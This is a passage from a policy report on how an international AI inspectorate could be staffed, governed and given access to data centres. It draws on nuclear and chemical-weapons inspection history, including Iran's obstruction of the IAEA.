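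The CTBTO rarely tests its inspectors at full scale. Its next integrated field exercise, planned for Namibia in 2026, was to be the first since 2014 (CTBTO, 2026). It was to involve about 250 participants and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. Twelve years is a long gap even for nuclear-test inspectors. An AI inspector trained in 2014 would have learned the job before the invention of the transformer, the type of model that now dominates the field.

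A roster works well for emergencies but could not handle routine approvals. In the earlier example, checking 10,000 training runs took 60,000 working days a year. If each rostered researcher gave 15 days a year, the organisation would need 4,000 of them, or four-fifths of the technical researchers at the top companies. It would need only 54 to carry out ten surprise inspections a year, each with eight specialists working for ten days.

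### Five ways to staff an AI inspectorate

Career inspectors would suit work that depends on memory and consistency, including auditing, interviewing, checking seals and leading teams. They take longest to recruit and train but cost least per year of useful work. Their knowledge of frontier AI is their weak point. Rockwood and colleagues suggest sabbaticals for nuclear inspectors, and an AI inspector could spend one at a university or a national testing institute without joining a company under inspection.

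Short fixed terms suit machine-learning researchers better than permanent posts. Someone who would not give up a company career for good might accept lower pay for three or four years of unusual work. They would answer only to the organisation during their term, but would soon be looking for their next job. The organisation would have to recruit constantly, and every departure would put someone who had read several companies' code back on the job market.

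National institutes could lend researchers almost at once. A loan of 30 would take about 15% of the technical specialists at the British and American institutes and the EU AI Office. It would also repeat UNSCOM's mistake, because Western governments would supply most of the people who judge China's compliance. The organisation could limit the damage by paying the salaries itself, capping any one country's share of the loans, and setting an end date for the whole arrangement. It could also confine borrowed researchers to training colleagues and developing methods, although in the first year it might have nobody else who could read the code.

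Researchers on leave from AI companies would have the most recent knowledge but the least independence, since they would probably keep their shares and expect to return to their old jobs. If a past job at Anthropic could reportedly lose Collin Burns the top post at the American centre, governments would object even more to an inspector who still worked for a developer. Companies could instead lend people to teach. An engineer from a frontier developer could help to design the data centre where inspectors train and explain how large training runs usually fail, without entering a competitor's premises or seeing an inspection report.

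The organisation could keep an on-call roster of academics, former inspectors and staff of national institutes. The roster would be most useful for surprise inspections, crises and rare specialities such as examining the inside of a chip. Employers would have to agree in advance to release people, and the organisation would need to retrain everyone on the roster every year or so.

The ratings in the table are judgements based on experience with nuclear and chemical inspections and with inspections in Iraq, because nobody has tried any of these arrangements for AI inspection.

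| Arrangement | Frontier expertise | Independence | Speed at the start | Cost to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career inspectors | Fades without regular retraining | High | Slow, over a year | Full salaries, low training cost per year worked |
| Fixed terms of three to five years | Good | Fairly high, weaker near the end | Months, if hiring is quick | Full salaries, constant recruitment |
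| Loans from national institutes | Good | Low if a few states supply most people | Weeks to months | Low if governments pay, higher if the organisation does |
| Leave from AI companies | Best | Very low | Weeks to months | Depends on who pays the salary |
| On-call roster | Varies, needs frequent retraining | Depends on members' main employers | Days once trained | Low until called |

A mix of staffing arrangements would work best. A permanent core could employ the auditors, analysts and team leaders, while researchers on fixed terms worked on the code and a roster of experts covered emergencies. Staff on loan would fill the gaps in the first two years. The permanent core has to be large enough to absorb the temporary staff. UNMOVIC planned to rotate its experts between inspections and analysis, but it had so few experienced people that the two divisions competed for them instead.

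### Shares, future jobs and home governments

Conflicts of interest would be more direct than in nuclear inspection, because many of the best candidates will own part of a company they might inspect. Suppose an inspector holds $2 million of shares in one developer, and reporting a violation there would cut the share price by 10%. The inspector would lose $200,000 by reporting it, more than a year's pay. Assigning the inspector only to other developers would not be enough, because a damaging report about a rival could raise the value of the inspector's shares.

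The safest rule is to require inspectors to sell all their shares in AI developers and major chip makers before they start. Shares that trade on a stock exchange are easy to sell, but shares in private companies may be impossible to sell at short notice, and some employees would lose shares they had not yet fully earned. The organisation could delay the appointment until the next opportunity to sell, or give the person work unrelated to any company's compliance. It should also ask about spouses' shares, since many researchers have partners in the same industry.

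Consultants need the same rules as staff. The IAEA had 280 consultants in June 2025 and has tightened their contracts to guard against conflicts of interest, including commercial advantage. An AI inspectorate would be tempted to use many consultants, because a researcher who refuses a three-year post may accept three weeks of work.

Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to control because an inspector may only be hoping for an offer. Someone in the last year of a contract may go easy on a company that might soon hire them. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period during which former staff may not work for anyone they inspected. If the organisation employed 300 researchers who stayed for five years on average, 60 would leave each year. Paying each of them for a year at the mid-level salary estimated earlier, $119,000, would cost about $7 million annually. An unpaid ban would cost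 the organisation nothing but would put off many applicants. After a year, some of the secrets former staff had seen would be out of date, but some of their skills would be too.

Inspectors who promise to ignore instructions from home may find it hard to do so, because their government can reward loyalty with a good post later or make it difficult for a disloyal inspector to regain a security clearance. The OPCW and the IAEA rely on staff rules and on their members' promises not to interfere. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors would instead work openly for their own governments and check each other's conclusions. That might satisfy Washington and Beijing, since each would have its own people on the spot, but it would offer less to the other members, who would depend on two rivals that might sometimes agree to overlook the same thing.

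Vetting can find undisclosed shareholdings, false qualifications and old disputes with an employer. It is much less likely to expose an intelligence officer whose government has prepared the cover story, and an international body has no intelligence service of its own to check that story. If it asked governments to vet their own nationals, those governments would in effect choose its staff.

The organisation has to limit how much harm a dishonest inspector could do. It could mix nationalities in every team, choose the team shortly before the visit, and issue all the equipment itself. It could also show inspectors only the files they need and record who opened them. UNMOVIC owned most of its equipment and shared information on a need-to-know basis. These measures protect documents and devices better than ideas, because a researcher who reads a company's training code can remember the most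 valuable part.

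## What do the members want, and how do their disagreements limit inspection?

The inspectors would answer to a governing board that includes the states they inspect. Those states would decide which sites the inspectors may enter, what happens to their reports, and whether their powers keep up with the technology.

### What the five groups want

The United States has been the bluntest. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI policy should be local because countries' needs differ, and that centralised control in the name of safety could end in tyranny. He added that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts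 developing countries out of the AI economy. He offered those countries American technology instead, with finance for poorer countries and volunteers to help them use it.

The United States has nevertheless accepted some commitments. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* noted that it signed the summit's Delhi Declaration alongside China, the EU and the rest of the G7, although it had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. In September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. But Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*, and explained, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

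Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on safeguards for military AI, including that no major operation should start without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reported his view that American laboratories must keep their lead. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. Washington seems willing to sign broad declarations and deal directly with Beijing, but it has shown no interest in letting an international body inspect American companies.

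China speaks more favourably of cooperation. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's more immediate concern is chips. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". China would probably want those controls eased before it let inspectors count its chips, since an accurate count would show the United States how well the controls were working.

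A third group of states has its own AI companies or makes things that chip production depends on. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea cooperate with American chip controls partly because they share the worry about China and value the alliance. They would also want to stop any country from attracting developers with lax rules. However, they may be less keen on inspection at home. Baker found that in nuclear negotiations, states objected most to inspection of the industries they led. Major uranium producers opposed safeguards on mines, and Japan wanted especially strict secrecy rules for inspectors. The Netherlands might likewise support inspection of a Californian data centre more readily than inspection of a Dutch factory that makes chip-printing machines.

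States without frontier AI have little for inspectors to see and worry more about being left behind. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing-cluster performance and China about 15%. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the processors used for AI. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants countries without frontier AI to keep access to open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. Gomes argues that restricting these models without offering an alternative would make poorer countries more dependent on foreign cloud companies and drive some users to unsupervised sources. Gomes therefore supports a body with functions like the IAEA's but also demands access to models. The New Delhi summit, the first in its series hosted by a Global South country,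 similarly emphasised inclusive growth, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Frontier developers have reasons both to support inspection and to resist it. OpenAI's founders asked for international inspections in 2023, but only of the most powerful projects. Belfield expects multinational companies to favour common rules, because they would rather take one set of tests than a dozen slightly different ones. But developers also have secrets to protect. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against an inspection protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets, and the negotiations collapsed in 2001. A developer might accept intrusive inspection if all its rivals had to accept it too, but it would lose customers if they did not.

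### Where their interests collide

Few governments have said what they would want from an AI inspectorate in any detail. The positions in the table are inferences from the interests above.

| Group | Whom to inspect | Governing board | Benefits of membership | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | American companies only if Chinese ones are open too | Unable to outvote Washington | Markets for American AI | A small circle |
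| China | American sites as closely as Chinese ones | Equal standing with the United States | Advanced chips | A small circle |
| States with AI or chip industries | Frontier developers first, their own factories last | Reserved seats | Fair terms for their companies | Governments, under strict secrecy |
| States without frontier AI | The two leading powers above all | One state, one vote | Computing power, models and training | All members |
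| Frontier developers | Every competitor on the same terms | No seat, but a technical advisory role | One set of tests | As few people as possible |

The benefits of membership could be the easiest point for members to bargain over. The IAEA promotes nuclear technology as well as inspecting it, and developing countries in its negotiations worried that new inspections would take money from technical assistance. Belfield would have an AI agency both promote and inspect AI. Before the Paris summit of 2025, its organiser, Anne Bouverot, proposed a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to finance computing in developing countries. But the United States already offers partner countries chips, models and finance, and Kratsios mentioned no requirement to accept inspectors in return. A government that can get these benefits from Washington has less reason to join an inspectorate for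 them.

Giving members access to models can also spread the danger the organisation exists to limit. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The organisation could therefore give members time on supervised computers instead of copies of the models. This would be safer, but it would be close to the dependence on foreign infrastructure that Gomes wants these countries to escape.

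Findings are harder to share out. A report that lists a country's largest data centres and their chips would interest its commercial rivals and any air force planning to bomb the centres, but a country that relies on foreign models has good reason to ask whether inspectors found them safe. The IAEA publishes a short statement of its safeguards conclusions and sends the full annual report only to member states, though copies have often leaked. According to an IAEA report quoted by Baker, no case of inspectors disclosing confidential information had been substantiated since 1970. That record is encouraging, but a company's training code is easier to copy than a uranium plant and probably worth more to a thief.

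### The nuclear bargain, and why it fits AI badly

The Non-Proliferation Treaty settled similar conflicts through a trade. Most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspection. In return, the treaty confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states with weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

Many states feared that inspection would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, because competitors in the five nuclear-weapon states would not face the same interruptions or risk of industrial espionage. Baker reports that the weapon states eased this fear by volunteering to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants, both in the original negotiations and in the 1990s, when members negotiated the additional protocol. The offers were meant to share the burden of inspection. They did little to prevent the spread of weapons, because the five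 could legally keep theirs.

The unequal terms still discourage some states from accepting further inspection. By March 2019, 175 states without nuclear weapons had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, but 47 of them had no additional protocol in force. Some lacked the money or expertise. According to Rockwood and colleagues, the hardest to persuade were states that refused on principle, citing the slow pace of nuclear disarmament or the lack of progress towards peace in the Middle East.

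An AI treaty on the same terms would exempt the United States and China, which account for about 90% of the computing performance in the estimates that Gomes cites. Voluntary offers would not make up for this. A nuclear-weapon state can open a commercial power station to inspectors without showing them where it makes bombs. AI developers, by contrast, train frontier models in commercial data centres, but a government that could choose which ones to open could leave out any used for this training.

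The other members would also have little power to make the two countries comply. If the board reported breaches to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA's does, either country could veto sanctions against itself. Each country's main reason to accept inspection would be to see what the other was doing.

The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for that. In the 1970s the Soviet Union rejected inspections for fear of espionage, so the two sides relied on satellites to count each other's missiles. From 1987, several treaties let each side inspect the other's missile sites, with annual quotas of 10 to 28 visits. The treaties did not have to exempt the strongest party, and visits did not need approval from a board of other states. But both sides had large arsenals, and each wanted the other's reduced. Trump's remarks in September suggest that his government thinks it is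 well ahead of China and would reveal more than it learned. An agreement may have to wait until Washington fears Chinese progress, or the loss of control over AI in either country, more than it values secrecy.

### Committee 25 and a list nobody could update

Disagreements among members can also prevent an established inspectorate from keeping up with technology. In 2005 the IAEA's Board created an advisory committee, open to all members and known as Committee 25, to recommend ways to strengthen safeguards. The secretariat gave it 18 proposals. One was to review the additional protocol's two lists, dating from 1997, of the manufacturing activities and equipment that states must report. The IAEA had taken its equipment list from one kept by nuclear exporters, who had since updated theirs six times.

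The secretariat also suggested adding activities that the lists had never covered. For example, it had no routine way to find out what happened to sensitive equipment that a state removed from a closed plant, or to check that certain particle accelerators were not producing material for weapons.

The committee's two-year mandate expired without agreement on even the most modest proposal. Rockwood and colleagues report that Iran led the resistance. The Board had just found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, so it had an obvious interest in keeping inspectors' powers as they were. Other states distrusted the governments behind the effort because of the misuse of intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some members tried to reverse improvements from the 1990s. Supporters of stronger safeguards remembered that inspectors in Iraq had failed to notice a secret weapons programme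 before 1991.

The secretariat kept all its existing powers, but it could not demand the extra information. The protocol has an unusually simple procedure for changing the lists. A working group advises the Board, the Board adopts the change, and the change takes effect four months later without a new treaty. By 2019 the Board had never convened the working group.

A list of AI chips not updated for two decades would be useless. An AI treaty could let the secretariat update technical lists itself, with each change taking effect unless a majority of the board rejected it within, say, 60 days. Opponents would then need a majority to stop a change, whereas under the IAEA's procedure they only need to keep the Board from acting.

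### The fight over tailoring inspections to each state

The IAEA's next dispute was about how to use powers it already had. Its staff had begun planning inspections country by country instead of facility by facility, an approach they called the state-level concept. At first they used it only for states that had qualified for lighter inspections, but by 2010 they planned to extend it to every country with a comprehensive agreement.

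Several members objected to the state-level concept in June 2012. Russia later accused the secretariat of taking decisions "behind closed doors", according to *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Mayhew, 2021). Critics feared that tailored inspections would let staff make political judgements and go easier on some countries than on others. They also suspected that a few governments would steer inspectors by supplying intelligence. In 2011 the Board had found Syria in breach by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, largely on the basis of American intelligence. Other states worried that the agency would use the concept to apply additional-protocol measures in countries that had never accepted the protocol.

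The concept's defenders thought the dispute was about more than how to plan inspections. Rockwood warned in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014) that some states were using it to deny the agency's right to look for undeclared nuclear material under comprehensive safeguards agreements. If they succeeded, a state without an additional protocol, such as Iran, could block an investigation into signs of secret activity. Rockwood was surprised that Russia led the challenge, because it had supported earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, had no comprehensive agreement itself. Rockwood's and Mayhew's accounts may make the critics' case look weaker than it was, since Rockwood had been an IAEA lawyer for 28 years and Mayhew set out to show that the concept developed naturally from older practice.

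Poor communication made the dispute worse. The secretariat had mentioned the concept in its annual safeguards reports since 2005, but the reports are long and technical, and a diplomat in a small mission may cover many other subjects. When the Director General presented an 11-page explanation in 2013, one senior official told the Board that the concept differed from the older integrated safeguards, and another said the two were the same.

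Tero Varjoranta, who took over the safeguards department that October, spent much of the next year consulting members. Staff grouped members' questions by subject and held technical meetings on each one. The longer paper that followed in 2014 got a much better reception, even from some of the loudest critics.

The secretariat did not need a vote to continue, because changes in how it applies existing powers do not require the Board's approval. In 2013 the Board took note of the report, which implies neither approval nor disapproval. By the end of 2019 the agency had prepared tailored plans for 131 states, which held 97% of the safeguarded nuclear material in countries with comprehensive agreements.

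The secretariat did much better in this dispute than in Committee 25 because it asked for patience rather than new duties. The drafters of an AI treaty could apply this lesson by giving inspectors broad powers at the start and leaving the methods to the secretariat. For example, the treaty could entitle inspectors to any evidence they need to establish how an operator used its chips, without listing the permitted instruments. Governments would see the risk in such an open-ended promise, and some would insist on a list. As a compromise, the secretariat could be free to change its methods but have to explain each change in a few pages and answer questions before using it.

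### Votes, seats and publication

A consensus rule might persuade the United States and China to join, because neither could be outvoted, but it would also give a state under investigation a veto. Under majority voting, the board could find a powerful member in breach, but that member could then obstruct visits or delay its payments. It might make sense to require broad agreement for new duties and a simple majority for findings about compliance, with the accused state allowed to speak but not vote. Washington and Beijing would probably accept this only if the evidence came from inspectors they trusted, which is one reason they would care so much about the nationality of the staff.

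The voting rule matters most when inspectors want to visit a suspected site. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council would have to approve an inspection, so 22 could block one by not voting for it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours, so 11 members can let it proceed by not voting against it. The chemical rule is better for AI, because an operator could use a long debate to delete training records. However, the rule has not been tested in practice, since no member had requested a surprise inspection by 2025.

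The IAEA's head can request a special inspection without a vote, but the state may refuse. The Board can then declare that access is "essential and urgent", which obliges the state to comply. In 1993 it did so for North Korea, which still refused. Rockwood and colleagues know of no other case before 2019 in which the agency formally used this power to seek access to an undeclared site. They think the power has weakened because the agency has been reluctant to use it. An annual quota, as in the American–Russian treaties, would make such visits routine, so the head of an AI inspectorate would not have to accuse a government each time.

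Reserved seats would keep important states involved. The IAEA's Statute reserves some Board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the rest of the membership elects the others. In practice, 13 seats are reserved and 22 are elected. An AI board could reserve seats for the states with the most computing power and those that make essential chip equipment. Taiwan would be hard to seat, because although it makes many of the most advanced chips, it is not a UN member and China would not accept it as a state. The IAEA already inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan without treating it as a member, so an AI inspectorate could inspect chip factories there on similar terms, but Taiwan would have no vote on the rules.

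The secretariat should also have some freedom to publish. If the board has to approve every report, a powerful member can block an awkward finding without disputing the facts. The treaty could require the secretariat to publish a short annual statement on each member, recording whether inspectors got the access they asked for and whether any questions remained open. Chip locations, code and unrepaired security flaws would stay confidential. Governments that rely on foreign models would then know which countries had kept inspectors out, although the statement would not force anyone to comply.

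### A small founding group, with or without China

If nearly every state joined, inspectors could follow chips across borders more easily, and developers would have fewer places to avoid inspection. But members would also bring their disputes over access, chips and military power into the organisation before inspections began. A small group could agree sooner and share more sensitive information, but states that joined later would have to accept rules they had not helped to write.

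Belfield proposes building an international AI agency in five phases, starting small. National institutes would first test a new generation of models. They would then share data and methods through their existing network, and governments would use the regular AI summits to turn the common methods into agreed safeguards. In the fourth phase the agency would begin monitoring, first by comparing what companies had published with what they had promised, and later by checking chips remotely. It would try inspecting the largest data centres only in the last phase, when inspectors might, for example, examine randomly chosen chips for tampering. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement likewise came some thirteen years after the organisation was founded.

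A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries an incentive to join. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. The agreement would need few founding members, because several steps in chip production depend on a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries. A country could not rely on stockpiled chips for long, since they soon fall behind new ones. But Belfield concedes that big importers without strong AI rules, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent the conditions.

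Belfield sees a good argument for including China, because the main AI powers would be less likely to undercut each other on safety if they all belonged to the same body. But Belfield considers an agency of American allies without China more likely, because relations between the United States and China are hostile, China objects to the chip controls, and the United States and its allies fear Chinese espionage. The Secure Chips Agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips if inspectors could verify its assurances. Beijing might well see this as being asked to accept inspection by its rivals in exchange for goods they had chosen to withhold.

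Developments since 2024 have made the early phases look less secure. The summits have turned from safety towards growth, which Kratsios welcomed. Even institutes in the same network cannot count on cooperation, as became clear in 2026 when the United States blocked early access for the British institute. Belfield's plan depends on Washington withholding chips from partners that refuse inspection, but current policy is to sell partners more chips. Kratsios also praised Trump for repealing a rule that had put partner countries such as India in a lower tier for AI exports.

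A founding group that included the United States but not China could still do useful work. According to figures Gomes cites, such a group could cover up to 85% of AI computing performance. Rules on containing dangerous models, testing them before release and reporting incidents would still be worth enforcing, because a model that escapes from an American laboratory is dangerous whatever Chinese companies are doing. A limit on training would be much harder to sustain, since American developers would object that it let Chinese rivals catch up.

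If the United States also stayed out, the remaining countries would have only about a tenth of the computing performance. They could still inspect data centres on their own territory, including American-owned ones, and gain experience with seals, records and company secrets. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, which is a good reason to start with whatever members will accept. But later reforms may not correct every early concession. The IAEA's powers have grown considerably since 1968, yet the five nuclear-weapon states still choose which of their sites to open to inspectors.

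## How would inspectors gain access to sites in many countries?

Governments sign treaties, but companies own most AI data centres. Suppose an AI inspectorate wants to send four inspectors to a site with 20,000 declared chips. A property company owns the building, and a cloud company runs the computers and rents them to an AI developer, a hospital and the host country's defence ministry. The inspectors would need the host government's cooperation several times before they reached the computers. Once inside, they would have to work among machines that hold other organisations' confidential data.

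### From the treaty to the airport

A treaty obliges a state to admit inspectors, but the state usually has to pass a law before it can make a cloud company let them in. The United States passed such a law for chemical inspections in 1998. Under it, officials can ask a judge for a warrant if a plant's owner refuses entry. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention only on condition that samples taken in America would not go to foreign laboratories. The Convention provides for neither exception. An AI inspectorate would therefore need to read each member's law as well as the treaty.

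The inspectorate also needs someone in each host government to answer its letters. According to Rockwood and colleagues, a quarter of the states with IAEA safeguards agreements had no nuclear authority or contact point for the agency at the end of 2017, and many of the existing authorities did not respond satisfactorily.

The inspectorate then proposes inspectors by name, and the state accepts or rejects each one before that person may work on its territory. This procedure is called designation. A state can reject an inspector without giving a reason. If repeated rejections impede inspections, the IAEA's Director General can take the matter to the Board, but the rejected inspectors still cannot work in that state.

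A government could badly weaken an AI inspectorate by accepting all the technicians and rejecting the few machine-learning researchers, leaving a team that could count chips but not read the code. To prevent this, the treaty could let states reject individuals but require them to accept a minimum number of inspectors in each speciality. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a useful rule that a state may not remove anyone from a team once it learns that the team is coming.

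An inspector whom a country has accepted may still need a visa. In 2017, about 180 states had safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Designated inspectors had trouble getting visas in 10% of these states, or about 18, and the IAEA had a limited number of designated inspectors or none in roughly 25%, or about 45. These figures are nearly ten years old and don't show how many inspections were lost. Many of the gaps may have done no harm, since about half of these states have little or no nuclear material. Rockwood and colleagues could not establish the reasons for the gaps. Some officials may have been hiding something, and others may not have known what their government had agreed to.

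Inspectors can lose access to sites even when two countries have long experience of inspecting each other. The United States and Russia stopped visiting each other's missile bases in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let visits resume under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. It complained that Western visa rules and closed airspace prevented its inspectors from travelling. The treaty expired in February 2026 without another inspection.

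The host finally receives notice of the visit. The table compares the time limits in the main nuclear and chemical agreements.

| Step | IAEA standard agreement (1970s) | Additional Protocol (1997) | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rejects a proposed inspector | Within 30 days | Within three months; silence means acceptance | Within 30 days; silence means acceptance |
| State issues a visa | As quickly as possible | Within a month, valid for at least a year | Within 30 days, valid for at least two years |
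| Inspectorate gives notice of a visit | 24 hours for the most sensitive plants, a week for others | 24 hours, or two hours at a site inspectors are already visiting | 12 hours for a challenge inspection, longer for routine ones |

Even two hours' notice would give a site enough time to stop a training run and delete its logs, though far too little to remove thousands of chips. Short notice works only if inspectors already hold valid visas, because the government would otherwise learn of the visit from their visa applications.

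### At the site

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, officials at the airport may check the inspectors' equipment against an approved list and hold back anything else. In a challenge inspection, up to 108 hours can pass between the team's arrival in the country and its entry to the site. During that time, inspectors may watch the site's exits and check departing vehicles. Similar checks at a data centre would catch a lorry full of chips leaving the site, but would not detect an engineer deleting files inside.

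Government escorts accompany the inspectors inside. The IAEA's standard agreement allows this as long as the escorts do not delay or impede the work. A cloud company would probably send its own engineers and a lawyer too. Any of these people can slow the visit without refusing anything, for example by mislaying a key or repeating a safety briefing. A team that loses two hours a day this way loses more than a full working day over a five-day visit.

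Since neither side will trust the other's instruments, the inspectors could bring two identical devices. The host would choose one at random to take apart, and the inspectors would use the other.

The host can also ask for managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The Additional Protocol lets a state protect commercial information in this way, as long as inspectors can still reach a credible conclusion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to settle the question by other means. For example, if the cloud company would not open one of its halls, it could let the inspectors measure the electricity and network traffic going into that hall.

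IAEA inspectors often take away samples of nuclear material or dust. AI inspectors could leave with only a few pages listing serial numbers, seal numbers and the result of each check, with a signed copy for the host. Chemical weapons inspectors can ask the host's staff to take photographs for them. The inspectors give the host their preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing an inspection and write a factual report within ten days. The host may comment on the report but cannot stop it.

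The report should also list anything the inspectors asked to see but were not shown. In 2017 some states refused to let IAEA inspectors take environmental samples. Others kept them out of places they wanted to check for undeclared nuclear material.

### How nuclear inspectors gained their rights

The IAEA's first inspection rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors. By 1968 members had extended them to large reactors and to plants that made or reprocessed fuel. But inspectors could inspect only the facilities and material named in a particular agreement, often one that a foreign supplier had insisted on. A state could therefore legally run an uninspected plant next door to an inspected one.

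The agreements that followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. While negotiating the standard text, governments rejected a South African proposal to restrict inspectors to the material a state had reported. The text nevertheless limited routine inspections to "strategic points", agreed places inside declared facilities. Inspectors could ask for a special inspection to go further, but Rockwood and colleagues know of only three formal uses of this power before 1991, all at declared locations.

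Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, but missed a secret weapons programme that Iraqi scientists were working on in other buildings at the same site. The programme came to light after the Gulf War of 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access than any safeguards agreement did.

In 1992 the IAEA's Board confirmed that the agency could carry out a special inspection anywhere in a state with a comprehensive agreement if it had reason to suspect unreported nuclear activities. The Additional Protocol of 1997 made visits to undeclared places less confrontational. Inspectors may ask to enter such a place to resolve a question or inconsistency in what the state has told them, without having to accuse anyone of a breach, and they may take environmental samples there.

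The wider access rights under the Additional Protocol seem to have helped. Baker found in 2023 that the older inspection system had repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities, while the system with the Protocol had no known major failure. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because very few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under the stronger system.

An AI treaty that admitted inspectors only to declared data centres would have the same weakness as the nuclear safeguards agreements of the 1970s. Drafters could include access to undeclared sites from the start, but some governments might then refuse to sign. Nuclear inspectors waited 40 years for a right of access to such sites they could routinely use, and they still have it only in states that accept the Additional Protocol.

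### Iran, where inspections have almost stopped

Iran has obstructed inspectors at several of these steps. In January 2007, after the UN imposed sanctions, it barred 38 inspectors. In October 2019 guards at the Natanz enrichment plant turned an inspector away, claiming that a detector had picked up traces of explosives, and Iran cancelled her accreditation. The IAEA disputed Iran's claim. In September 2023 Iran withdrew the designation of several experts in uranium enrichment. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said they made up about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. He called the decision disproportionate but acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

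Iran had also stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021. Since then, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors have been unable to make the protocol's short-notice visits anywhere in the country. They have also had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities that day, before the visit took place, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its field work when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. In November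 2026 it still did not know exactly where the new plant was.

Iran's president signed a law on 2 July 2025 suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that nothing allowed a state to suspend its safeguards agreement. In September he and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities and for reporting on those that had been bombed. Ten weeks later, on 20 November, the Board passed a resolution asking Grossi to report on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

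Inspectors could still visit some undamaged facilities, but they had to rely on satellite images for the others. In February 2026 the images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The agency could not see what the vehicles were carrying and asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran refused. It had already told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

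The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped all field work there. It carried out one inspection in the following three months, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant on 1–3 June. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and 13 of them were not hit in the attacks of June 2025. Three of those 13 are at Bushehr. Inspectors did not get into the other ten between the February attacks and the agency's June report. They visited Bushehr again in September.

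The agency last had a full account of Iran's stockpile in June 2025, when it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). In a statement to the Board, the IAEA (2026) said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" at the bombed sites, meaning its records no longer show where the material has been. If inspectors returned, they would have to find and measure it all again.

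In November 2026 Grossi suggested that Iran take "incremental steps" to let inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. At the Board meeting six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). State-run Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that holding Iran responsible would mean blaming the victim instead of the aggressor.

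The attacks clearly explain why the inspectors left. They are a weaker explanation for Iran's failure to send the written report on its bombed facilities and their uranium, because inspectors don't have to enter a dangerous site to read it. However, Iran may fear that its enemies would use the report to choose their next targets.

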